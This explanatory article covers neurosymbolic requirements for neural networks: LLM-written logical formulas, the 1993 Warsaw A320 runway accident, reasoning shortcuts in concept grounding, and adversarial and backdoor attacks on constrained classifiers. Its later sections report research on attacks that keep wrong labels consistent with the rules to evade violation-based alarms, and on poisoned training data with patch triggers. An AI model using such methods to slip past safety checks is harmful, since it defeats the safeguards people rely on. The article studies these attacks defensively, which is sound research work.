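The eleven models in the test were all open-weight (anyone can download and run them), so the results don't show what the strongest current models can do. The best was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with an average F1 of 0.786, and the worst was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 0.040. Recall was generally higher than precision (0.838 against 0.796 for GPT-OSS-120B), which suggests that incorrect formulas were more often too weak than too strong.

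The best model can do better in practice than its average score of 0.786 suggests. That average covers ten combinations of instructions and output formats, and a task counts as 0 if the model produced no usable formula. GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.984 in its best setting, which had it reason step by step and write the requirements as Python code. Gemma 4 31B reached 0.991.

Bortolotti and colleagues then took the formulas that three models had written in this setting and built each one into a semantic probabilistic layer.

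| Model | Usable formulas, out of 18 | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18 | 16 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 10 |

A formula is "exactly right" if it admits the same outputs as the reference, as 37 of the 41 usable formulas did. The finished systems were on average almost as accurate as those built on the reference formulas, with a difference in F1 of less than 0.03. (F1 here measures the predictions, not the formulas as it did earlier.) Five of the 13 failures came from faulty formulas, of which three were contradictory and two left out some of the labels. In the other eight, the model wrote no formula or the program crashed.

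Among the usable formulas, the worst fault was in a task about two pictures with two coloured shapes in each. An output describes all four shapes, and it is valid if both pictures have the same number of colours or the same number of kinds of shape. Qwen3-8B's formula allowed only 2% of the 5,265 valid descriptions, or roughly 100, and the F1 of the predictions fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Some of that drop had another cause, because the other two models wrote exactly right formulas for this task and F1 still fell by 0.04 and 0.05. The layer with Qwen3-8B's formula made almost every valid answer impossible, but F1 didn't fall further because it counts labels one at a time, so a wrong description with several correct labels still earns credit.

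In a route-finding task, two of the models wrote formulas that were too weak. The map has 4×4 squares, and an output marks the steps between neighbouring squares that belong to the route. The reference admits 184 routes, while both formulas admitted 322 outputs, 1.75 times as many. We get exactly 322 if we require one marked step each at the start and the goal, and either none or two at every other square, but don't forbid closed loops elsewhere. The models had almost certainly left out the ban on loops, although the description stated it.

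The mistake had little effect in the tests. F1 fell by 0.03 for one model and 0.01 for the other, and no prediction contained a stray loop. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the network learned from its training examples to give such outputs a low probability. They limit this explanation to data like those used in training. Nothing rules out a loop on an unfamiliar input.

These results came from detailed descriptions that spelled out each rule. The ROAD-R description, for example, lists which kinds of road user exclude one another. When Bortolotti and colleagues used shorter descriptions of the kind a non-expert might write, only 22 of the 40 usable formulas were exactly right. For one driving task, the short description had the car move forward if and only if "it is allowed to proceed and the road ahead is clear". GPT-OSS-120B's formula left out 5 of the 25 labels, including the one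 for following another vehicle, and the other two models' formulas left out 6.

For ROAD-R, GPT-OSS-120B used the short description to write a formula that allowed 77 times as many outputs as the experts' list of requirements, and 12% of the resulting predictions violated the experts' list. With Qwen3-8B's formula, every prediction violated it. In both cases, the predictions still satisfied the formula that the layer enforced.

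A faulty formula can also admit the right number of outputs, so counting them doesn't always reveal the fault. In the chest X-ray task, the number of findings determines a severity code, and the reference admits 16 outputs. Given the short description, Olmo 3 wrote a formula that admitted a different set of 16, and the predictions had an F1 of 0.

Even the reference formulas do not fully define what is right. In the smaller of the two driving tasks, the reference admits 512 outputs. The detailed description mentions two facts about roads but tells the model not to encode them: a light is never red and green at once, and the road is clear exactly when it contains no vehicle, person or other obstacle. Adding these facts would leave 192 outputs. Bortolotti and colleagues left them out on purpose because they treat the scene labels as inputs to the driving rules, and the car must still stop whenever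 "red light" is true. But to be scored as exactly right on this task, a model must admit 320 outputs that the description implies are impossible.

### The landing at Warsaw

Faulty requirements caused harm long before anyone wrote requirements for neural networks. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

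An A320 slows down with its wheel brakes and two other devices. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels, and thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Both can be disastrous in the air, so the aircraft's software allowed them only when its sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions, which we can write as two requirements:

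spoilers → (both main landing gears compressed, or the wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots)

reversers → both main landing gears compressed

A landing gear counted as compressed when it carried at least 6,300 kilograms.

Earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a strong tailwind and tilted the aircraft slightly to the right to counter the crosswind. The right landing gear touched the runway first, 770 metres from its start. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left gear did not compress until nine seconds later. By then the aircraft had travelled another 755 metres, and 1,275 metres of runway remained. The wheels had not turned fast enough to meet the alternative condition for the spoilers either. According to the Commission, the tyres were sliding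 on a film of water, probably from the beginning.

The pilots had moved the reverser levers to full about five seconds before the left gear compressed, but they could not override the software. Once both gears were compressed, the spoilers and reversers deployed within a few seconds, but the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

A rough calculation suggests that the nine seconds were decisive. The aircraft slowed by about 2.1 metres per second squared on average during the rollout. If it had done so from the first touch, at 87.5 metres per second, it would have stopped in about

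87.5² / (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,820 metres,

and it had 2,030 metres of runway left at that point. This assumes that the devices would have worked as well earlier in the landing as they did later.

The Commission's findings imply, but don't state outright, that the software met its requirements. The aircraft was in working order, and the spoilers and reversers stayed locked until the conditions were met, then operated. The fault was in the requirements, which were too strict. They ruled out the output "spoilers out" when an aircraft was on a runway and needed to stop, and the pilots could not override this.

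The Commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions, not to the requirements. The crew landed too fast and too far along the runway, with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots, when they could still have broken off the landing. The Commission also cited the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual. It recommended that Airbus study a way for crews to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the conditions are not met.

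An override would also be dangerous, because a crew could then deploy the devices in the air by mistake. Loosening a requirement that is too strict can easily make it too weak. The designers had to decide before the landing which readings from two kinds of sensor would allow deployment, and they could not have discovered that they had chosen wrongly by checking the software against its requirements.

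### Why a list cannot show that it is complete

An engineer who has found and fixed several faults would like a proof that nothing is missing. A list is complete in this sense if every output in its feasible set is also in R:

𝒴_Π ⊆ R.

No proof based only on a list of requirements can show that the list is complete. Most US cities let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City generally forbids it. Suppose a company in Los Angeles and another in New York use the same list, which has no requirement about turning at a red light. The list may be complete in Los Angeles, but it is incomplete in New York. A proof based only on the list would be the same in both cities, so if it certified the list as complete in Los Angeles, it would wrongly do so in New York too. The same argument works for any output in the feasible set, because we can always describe a situation in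 which that output should have been forbidden.

A program can still find contradictions in a list of requirements, count the outputs that the list admits, and identify requirements that follow from others, all without using R.

Engineers can also prove that a list is complete relative to some other statement. They might write a short safety rule, such as "never drive forward unless the light is green", and have a program check whether the list implies it. For the traffic-light rule, the program would return the counterexample "not green, clear, forward". This check helps because people can judge one sentence more reliably than 243 requirements. But someone also had to write the safety rule, and it could also be incomplete. The converse rule passes this check and would still strand a car on any road without traffic lights.

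When the list is short, a person can read every row of the truth table and decide whether it should be there. We found the faults in the traffic-light rule this way, but we relied on knowledge of roads that the table doesn't contain. The method quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. ROAD-R's requirements allow nearly five million outputs, and reading them at one per second, day and night, would take 58 days.

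A single correct output outside the feasible set proves that the requirements are too strict. Giunchiglia and colleagues applied this test to ROAD-R, discarding every requirement that the human-made labels violated. But correct outputs can't reveal a missing requirement, however many are collected, because they include no examples of what should be forbidden.

Even if someone reads every row with perfect judgment, R can still be wrong, because we have treated it as a fixed set of outputs and what the system should do depends on the input. "Green, clear, forward" is normally the right output, but it is wrong when an ambulance is about to cross. A list written with only those three labels must either always allow this output, including when the ambulance is coming, or always forbid it, which would keep the car from ever crossing at a green light.

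The engineers can add a label for approaching ambulances and a requirement that uses it, but only if they think of ambulances. They also have to think of police officers directing traffic, flooded junctions and whatever else might make it wrong to drive through a green light, and the list does not show them which situations they have missed.

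## Do the labels in a requirement mean what their names say?

Even a complete and correct list of requirements can fail to protect anyone, because "pedestrian" in a formula is only the name of a number that the network outputs. If an engineer renamed it "label 7" throughout the system, the constrained output layer would work the same way. The number indicates a pedestrian only if it is high when the image shows one and low when it doesn't. This link between a label and the things in the world it should refer to is called grounding.

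Engineers can set the meaning of some labels themselves, such as "stop", which means stop because they connected that output to the brakes. "Pedestrian" has to get its meaning from training, and the training data may not provide it. Marking every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of street images is expensive, whereas a recording of a drive already shows whether the car stopped. Many neurosymbolic systems therefore learn from data that give the right final answer for each image, such as "stop", but not the right intermediate labels, called concepts. A network predicts the concepts from the image, and the requirements determine the answer from the concepts.

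### Right answers from wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a neuro-symbolic system gives accurate answers that comply with the requirements, but does so by grounding its concepts incorrectly.

The first example is a network that learns to read handwritten digits from sums. It has only two training examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. The network reads each image separately, and the requirement is that its two readings add up to the answer.

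| Image shows | Intended reading | Alternative reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The alternative gets all four digits wrong, but both sums are correct, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The network can read the 4 as any of ten digits if it adjusts its reading of the 5 to match, and it can read the 3 as anything from 0 to 5. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 readings that fit the data, of which 59 are wrong.

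Two more examples would remove all 59. The first gives two images of a 5 with the sum 10, so the network must read each as 5, which forces it to read the 4 correctly too. The second gives a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8, so the network must also read the 3 correctly, and therefore the 2.

In one driving example, the car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. One model reports both correctly, while another systematically mistakes each for the other. Both models meet the requirement, so more data of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

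| In the scene | Correct model reports | Confused model reports | Both answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | go |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Red light | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| Both | both | both | stop |

The table covers every combination of the two concepts, and the two models give the same answer in each row. So images labelled only "stop" or "go" can't distinguish the models, however many there are.

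### Why accurate answers do not reveal a shortcut

Let g be the true concepts in a scene, α(g) the concepts that the model reports, and β the function by which the requirements turn concepts into an answer. The model answers correctly if

β(α(g)) = β(g).

Training and testing on answers check only this equation, but correct grounding requires α(g) = g. We can infer correct grounding from correct answers only if β gives a different answer for every combination of concepts. In the driving example, three combinations lead to "stop". A network that sees the whole image could report any of the three in each of the three scenes where the car should stop, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings always give the right answer. Of these, 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut reports a red light and no pedestrian every time the car should stop.

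Marconato and colleagues prove in general that if different concepts can lead to the same answer, and the network is flexible enough to represent any mapping, then even unlimited error-free data are not enough to identify the correct mapping.

This result need not hold for a less flexible network. In the full version of the addition task, training covers every pair of digits and the network reads each image separately. Pairs of equal digits then determine how the network must read each digit. For example, two 7s add up to 14, and two identical readings add up to 14 only if each is 7. Exhaustive data help here because swapping the labels 6 and 7 would change some of the sums. They don't help in the driving example because swapping the labels "pedestrian" and "red light" never changes whether "pedestrian or red light" is true.

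The confused driving model complies on every input, because the theorem applies to it as to any other network. Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts are harmless if people need only accurate and compliant answers to the original question, but can cause harm when the concepts are used for something else. They imagine putting the same network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian on the road. When someone steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on and still complies with the new requirements.

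Because of the same confusion, an explanation of why the car stopped for a person would wrongly cite a red light. Similarly, a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would actually be about red lights if it relied on this network to define "pedestrian".

It is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems. Marconato and colleagues cite many cases from benchmarks, where researchers can compare the model's concepts with the true ones.

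### Satisfying a rule by never triggering it

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning either of its concepts. "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false, so a network that never reports a pedestrian always satisfies "pedestrian → stop".

Training can push a network towards this if it penalizes violations of the rule. For the earlier image of a person in the road, the network gave "pedestrian" a score of 0.1 and "stop" a score of 0.2, so the probability of a violation is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Raising "stop" by 0.01 reduces that probability by 0.001, but lowering "pedestrian" by 0.01 reduces it by 0.008. The engineer wrote the rule to make the car stop, but on this image it mostly trains the network to overlook the person. Only labels for pedestrians or for the right action would counteract this.

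Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, measured this effect with handwritten digits. They removed the label from every image of a 6 and gave the network the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original image is a 6. A network that reads upside-down sixes as nines could satisfy this rule by learning what a 6 looks like, but it could also do so by no longer reading upside-down sixes as nines.

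| Method | All digits read correctly | Upside-down sixes not read as 9 | Sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

Without the rule, the network read about two-thirds of the upside-down sixes as nines. Semantic Loss, a training penalty based on the probability of breaking the rule, reduced that share to zero. The network then satisfied the rule on every test image of a 6 but recognised none of them, and its overall accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. A constrained output layer would not have corrected these outputs, because they already satisfied the rule.

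DeepStochLog mostly avoided the problem, as did Takemura and Inoue's method, which encodes the rules as matrices. On a second collection of digits, however, DeepStochLog recognised only 56.6% of the sixes, and Takemura and Inoue's method only 42.4%.

### Counting the possible meanings

An engineer can look for shortcuts before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a problem of assigning concept names to the network's outputs. Each output should stand for one concept, and the constraints limit which names the outputs can have. If the intended assignment is the only one that satisfies the constraints, there is no shortcut.

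In one of their examples, four outputs n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃ should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The constraints are that n₀ and n₃ add up to 3, and that n₁ and n₂ add up to 3. If each digit belongs to exactly one output, eight assignments work:

| n₀ | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | intended |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | shortcut |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | shortcut |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | shortcut |
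| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | shortcut |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | shortcut |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | shortcut |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | shortcut |

Their repair procedure first searches for any shortcut, say the one in the second row. It picks an output that has the wrong value in this shortcut, such as n₁, and adds a constraint that fixes, or "pins", it to the intended value, here n₁ = 1. Two assignments remain, the intended one and 3, 1, 2, 0. The procedure finds this last shortcut, adds n₀ = 0, and stops. Every round removes at least one shortcut, so the procedure always finishes.

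The information in the pins has to come from someone who knows what n₁ should stand for, not from the rules. In a real system, that person usually provides it by labelling examples of the concept.

Checking only whether two names can be swapped can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, wrapping from 2 back to 0. Swapping any two names breaks a constraint, but shifting all three by one or two places does not, so 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 are both shortcuts.

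Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a problem has no shortcut is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that no choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. If there is a shortcut, anyone can prove it by writing down the second assignment and checking it against the constraints. Nobody knows a similarly short proof, for every case, that there is no second assignment. A method that solved every case in a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists expect to be false but nobody has disproved.

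Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a Boolean formula. It is at least as hard as deciding whether any shortcut exists, because an exact count would also show whether one exists.

Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. The engineer has a catalogue of possible pins, some of which fix several outputs at once, and wants the fewest that leave only the intended assignment. This is at least as hard as set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from an overlapping collection that together contain every item on a list. The step-by-step repair avoids this difficulty because it can use more pins than necessary.

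These results concern the worst case, and individual tasks can be much easier. On eight benchmark tasks, the search for shortcuts took about half a second or less, although it stopped once it had found 10,000. It reached that limit on BDD-OIA, a set of real street scenes with 21 concepts. The repair procedure then pinned all 21 concepts, so someone would have had to state what each one means. The constraints for this task came from only a handful of made-up examples, and the full training data would probably rule out some of the shortcuts.

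The repair failed on SDD-OIA, another driving task with 21 outputs. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure to weak constraints, but that can't be the whole explanation, because pinning all 21 outputs would leave only the intended assignment.

### Labels and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some of the training images. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) tests how much labelling is needed on a version of digit addition called MNIST-EvenOdd. Its training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and each pair is either all even or all odd. The even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network could read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 and still get all four sums right.

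Labelling every image of a 4 or a 9 did little by itself. The three methods Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested got F1 scores of 0.01, 0.12 and 0.22 for reading all ten digits. In principle, a network that reads the 4 correctly can work out the other even digits, because 4 + 8 = 12 gives the 8, 4 + 6 = 10 gives the 6, and these give the 2 and the 0. The networks did not learn this solution. When the researchers also rewarded them for spreading their readings across all the digits, two of the methods rose to 0.96 and 0.98, but the third reached only 0.31.

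Andolfi and Giunchiglia's remedy uses prototypes. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples, and the network classifies a new image by how close its point is to each prototype. So when training adjusts the network to get a sum right, the adjustment also depends on which labelled digits the images resemble.

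One labelled image per digit made a large difference. The table shows the share of digits read correctly. For the middle column, the researchers first trained the networks on the labelled images and more than 150 altered copies.

| Method | No labelled digits | Labelled digits used for pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 8% | 64% | 97% |
| Semantic Loss | 8% | 52% | 98% |
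| Logic Tensor Networks | 13% | 51% | 95% |
| CCN+ | 3% | 33% | 96% |

CCN+ is one of the constrained output layers that researchers have proved comply with their requirements. Without labelled digits, it classified 3% of digits correctly, below the 10% expected from random guessing. With prototypes, it classified 96% correctly, and the guarantee was the same in both cases.

Prototypes worked less well when some concepts had no labelled example. In a task about coloured shapes, DeepProbLog with prototypes had an F1 of 0.94 when every concept had an example, 0.65 when one had none and 0.42 when two had none. Without prototypes it scored 0.25.

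The gains were also small on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real street scenes, for which Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images. F1 for the concepts rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but it varied so much between training runs that the difference could be chance. The network merged different concepts into one less often, and this improvement was clearer. Some concepts in the dataset have only a few examples, and a single frame may not show why a car stopped.

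### Extra rules

More rules can also remove shortcuts, if they distinguish concepts that the old rules treated alike. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that a light is never red and green at once, though they report no test of this remedy. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would then break the rule when someone crosses in front of a green light, unless it misread the green light too, which a flexible network might still do.

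For the two sums at the start of this section, we can count how many of the 60 readings remain possible if the training data contain more information about each pair.

| Information about each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Reading the 4 as 5 and the 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product, and the same is true of swapping the 2 and the 3. Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product and state that only the intended reading then remains, but these swapped readings also remain unless the comparison is used to determine the order.

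Even when only one reading fits, training may not find it. Takemura and Inoue tested this with the digits 0 to 4 and four kinds of sum: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three readings fit these sums. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only the correct one. The last column also includes 0 + 3 and 0 + 4.

| Method | Four sums | Five sums | Seven sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
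| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A network that reads only 0 and 1 correctly would score about 41%, so the first two methods had probably learned a shortcut from the four sums. The extra sums corrected them but did not help the other two methods. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is so far below chance that the set-up may partly explain it.

Engineers who can't add more labels or rules can still find out which concepts to distrust. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called *bears*, which trains five to ten networks on the same task while encouraging differences in what their concepts stand for. All the networks give accurate answers, but one may confuse pedestrians with red lights while another does not. Where the networks disagree about a concept, the training data have not determined its meaning, so people can label that concept first. Agreement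 is weaker evidence about a concept's meaning, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### When every constrained output has a label

Reasoning shortcuts are mainly a problem when requirements mention concepts that nobody labelled in the training data. In ROAD-R, by contrast, people labelled the road users, their actions and the traffic lights, so a network that confused pedestrians with red lights would have scored badly on both. A network trained on these labels can still miss a pedestrian, but that is an ordinary error that shows up in testing. Labelling only some situations gives less protection, because a flexible network can learn the right concepts in those and the wrong ones elsewhere. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut takes labelled examples of every combination of concepts.

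The labels must also mean what the requirement assumes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two images from BDD-OIA in which people are crossing in front of the car. The first has the pedestrian label because the car stopped for them. In the second, the light was also red, and the pedestrian label is missing because the people were not the reason the car stopped. A network that reproduced these labels perfectly would label the second scene as having a red light and no pedestrian, which is exactly when the ambulance's rules allow it to drive on.

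## Can a manipulated input produce a compliant wrong answer?

A network whose labels have the right meaning on ordinary images can still misread an image that someone has altered to fool it. Such an adversarial input often looks unchanged to a person. The compliance theorem holds for every input, including these, so any successful attack on a system with a constrained output layer produces a compliant wrong answer.

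### Why no requirement can express robustness

A system is robust at an input x if no small change to x alters its output. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, define this for inputs that the system gets right:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x).

Here x′ is the altered input and ε limits the size of the alteration. In most of the experiments below, ε is the most that any pixel may change, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

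Robustness compares the outputs for two inputs, but a requirement applies to one output at a time, so no list of requirements can allow every system with stable outputs and rule out all others. A system that outputs "pedestrian, stop" for every image is stable, and so is one that always outputs "no pedestrian, go". The list would therefore have to allow both outputs for every image. But then it would also allow an unstable system that outputs "pedestrian, stop" for one image and "no pedestrian, go" for a copy with one slightly brighter pixel.

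The same argument works for any two outputs. It also applies to requirements that mention the input, because each of the two stable systems would have to satisfy them for every image. A list of conditions on outputs can force stability only if it allows just one output, which leaves the network with nothing to predict.

A constrained output layer can pass an error from one label to another. In the driving example, "pedestrian" scored 0.8, so clamping upwards raised "stop" from 0.3 to 0.8. If an attacker lowers "pedestrian" to 0.3, the clamp leaves "stop" at 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the output changes from "pedestrian, stop" to "no pedestrian, go", so changing one score makes both labels wrong.

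### How one misread digit becomes two

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2019) works through a small example of this. A network reads two images of handwritten digits, each between 1 and 4, and the system requires the digits to add up to 5. The first image shows a 1 and the second shows a 4. For the first image, the network gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1. The second image is almost unreadable, so the network gives "4" a probability of 0.251 and each of the other digits just under 0.25.

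An attacker now alters the first image so that the network gives "1" a probability of 0.1 and "2" a probability of 0.9. The second image stays the same. We multiply the two digits' probabilities to get the probability of each pair. The table shows these probabilities before the system applies the constraint.

| Reading | Adds up to 5 | Original images | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 (correct) | yes | 0.226 | 0.025 |
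| 2, 3 | yes | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 2, 4 | no | 0.025 | 0.226 |
| All readings that add up to 5 | | 0.251 | 0.250 |

Without the constraint, the attack changes the output from "1, 4" to "2, 4", which gets only the first digit wrong.

The constrained system sets the probability of "2, 4" to 0 and renormalises the rest, as a semantic probabilistic layer does. On the original images, this raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.226 to about 0.9. After the attack, it makes "2, 3" the most probable answer, also at about 0.9, even though both digits are wrong.

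The rule itself is true, since the digits do add up to 5. Teso concludes that making one network in such a system robust isn't enough, because an error in any other network can spread in the same way. He also suggests that an attacker who knows the rules could use them to find the smallest change that corrupts a chosen label.

In this example, the attack would be hard to notice from Z(x), the total probability of the compliant readings, which the layer computes anyway. Z(x) falls only from 0.251 to 0.250, because the second image is so unclear that the chance of a matching second digit is about a quarter whatever the network reads in the first. The final output doesn't reveal the attack either, because 2 and 3 add up to 5. Only the raw prediction, "2, 4", visibly breaks the rule.

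The outcome would be different if the second image were clear and the network gave "4" a probability of 0.97 and each other digit 0.01. After the same attack, "1, 4" would have a probability of 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097, and "2, 3" only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The constraint would then undo the attack, and the total would fall from 0.874 to 0.106, which is easy to notice. But if the attacker could raise the probability of "2" to 0.999, the system would again output "2, 3". When the readings of the two images conflict, the constraint favours the one with the higher probability, and a strong attack can give the wrong reading a very high probability.

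### Broken rules as an alarm

A system can refuse to answer when an output breaks the rules, instead of correcting the output. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system. In one example, the rules include "a cat is an animal" and "a vehicle is not an animal". If an attacker alters a picture of a motorbike until the network outputs "cat", the network might not also output "animal". The output would then break the first rule, which lets the system detect the attack.

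Their system adds up how badly an output breaks each rule and rejects the input if the total exceeds a limit. They set the limit to reject about 10% of a set of unaltered images. They also penalised broken rules during training, but nothing forced the outputs to comply.

The table gives results for photographs of seven kinds of animal, with 26 further labels such as "mammal" and "bird". The attackers had full access to the network. Each percentage is the share of attacked images that the system handled correctly, counting rejected images as correct.

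| Attack | Uses the rules | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-T | no | 18.0% | 97.3% |
| FAB-T | no | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| APGD-CE | no | 51.1% | 66.6% |
| Melacci and colleagues' own | yes | 31.7% | 60.7% |

Rejection stopped nearly all of the attacks in the first two rows. It was much weaker against an attacker who knew the rules and searched for an altered image whose wrong labels were consistent with each other. When the same attack was prepared on a substitute network without using the rules, the system was correct on 98.3% of images. That attacker had neither the rules nor access to the real network, so not knowing the rules explains only part of the difference.

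APGD-CE, an attack that ignores the rules, did nearly as well as the one that used them. Melacci and colleagues explain that it produces images which the network misclassifies with high confidence, and the wrong labels can happen to satisfy the rules. Keeping the rules secret is therefore not a complete defence. Rejection also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 99.1% to 93.2%.

The alarm worked less well on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs sorted into 100 classes and 20 broader groups. The rules for this dataset mostly link each class to its group. Attacks often changed both at once, so the wrong class came with its matching group. Against the attacker who knew the rules, rejection raised the score only from 31.4% to 37.6%.

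Melacci and colleagues call outputs "strongly paired" if they follow the rules about as well on unfamiliar inputs as on normal ones, which leaves the alarm for broken rules with nothing to detect. They point out that a penalty during training leaves outputs less strongly paired than hard constraints would. A constrained output layer is the extreme case, because its outputs never break a rule and so could never set off the alarm.

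### Attacks that respect the rules

Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, measured how many attacks a similar check would catch. They arranged the labels of Pascal-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, in a hierarchy taken from WordNet, a database of English words. The check requires every broad label in the output to have at least one of its narrower labels there too. If an attack removes "boat" but leaves "vehicle" with no other type of vehicle, the output fails the check.

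The attacks being compared were each designed to remove one label from the output without changing any pixel by more than 0.004. That is about the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, since it stores each colour in 256 steps. The results below are for ML-GCN, a classifier that learns which labels tend to occur together.

| Aim of the attack | Succeeded | Caught by the check |
|---|---|---|
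| Remove the label, whatever happens to the others | 100% | 71.9% |
| Remove the label and keep all the others | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Remove the label and whatever else the hierarchy demands | 100% | 0% |

The second kind of attack is the easiest to catch because it is designed to leave the broader labels in place. An attack that follows the hierarchy instead removes "boat" and "vehicle" together, so the check detects no violation. These attacks succeeded on every image, and the check caught none of them.

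The 72% in the first row depends heavily on the classifier. With two other classifiers, the check caught only 37% and 43% of the same kind of attack. It still caught none of the attacks that respected the hierarchy, which succeeded on 93% and 94% of images.

In *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood and Elhamifar later raised the limit on changes to 0.01 per pixel. On ML-GCN and Pascal-VOC, 75.5% of ordinary attacks then succeeded and passed the check, up from 28.1% in the earlier experiment. The larger limit may not explain the whole increase, because the two papers chose target labels and averaged over them differently. Of the attacks designed to pass the check, 99.4% succeeded and passed.

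None of these classifiers had a constrained output layer, so an attack could leave contradictions that the check could detect. If a layer enforced the hierarchy, the check would have to run on the raw prediction, and the attacks in the last row would still pass.

Even when the alarm checks raw predictions, it is useful only if unaltered images rarely trigger it. The road-scene network RCGRU usually broke ROAD-R's requirements on unaltered images, so the alarm would go off almost all the time.

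### Which wrong answers the rules exclude

Rules do protect against an attacker who wants an answer the rules forbid. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* using backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with part of the training data so that a trigger in an image, such as a small patch, makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally.

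One study tampered with 10% of the training examples and compared an ordinary network with DeepProbLog, which runs a logic program on a neural network's readings to derive its answer. In one task, the system receives an image of a digit and a second digit as a plain number, and must output their product. The trigger planted in those examples can change how the network reads the image, but it can't change the second number or the rules of multiplication.

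Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of an answer y as

R(y) = max_z Pr_c [ z × c = y ],

where z is the network's reading of the image and c is the second number. It is the share of cases in which the attacker would get y by always forcing the most useful reading. The table compares it with the measured success of a patch trigger. Reachability is rounded and treats the ten possible second numbers as equally common.

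| Answer the attacker wants | Reachability | Success, ordinary network | Success, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 24 | 10% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0.0% |

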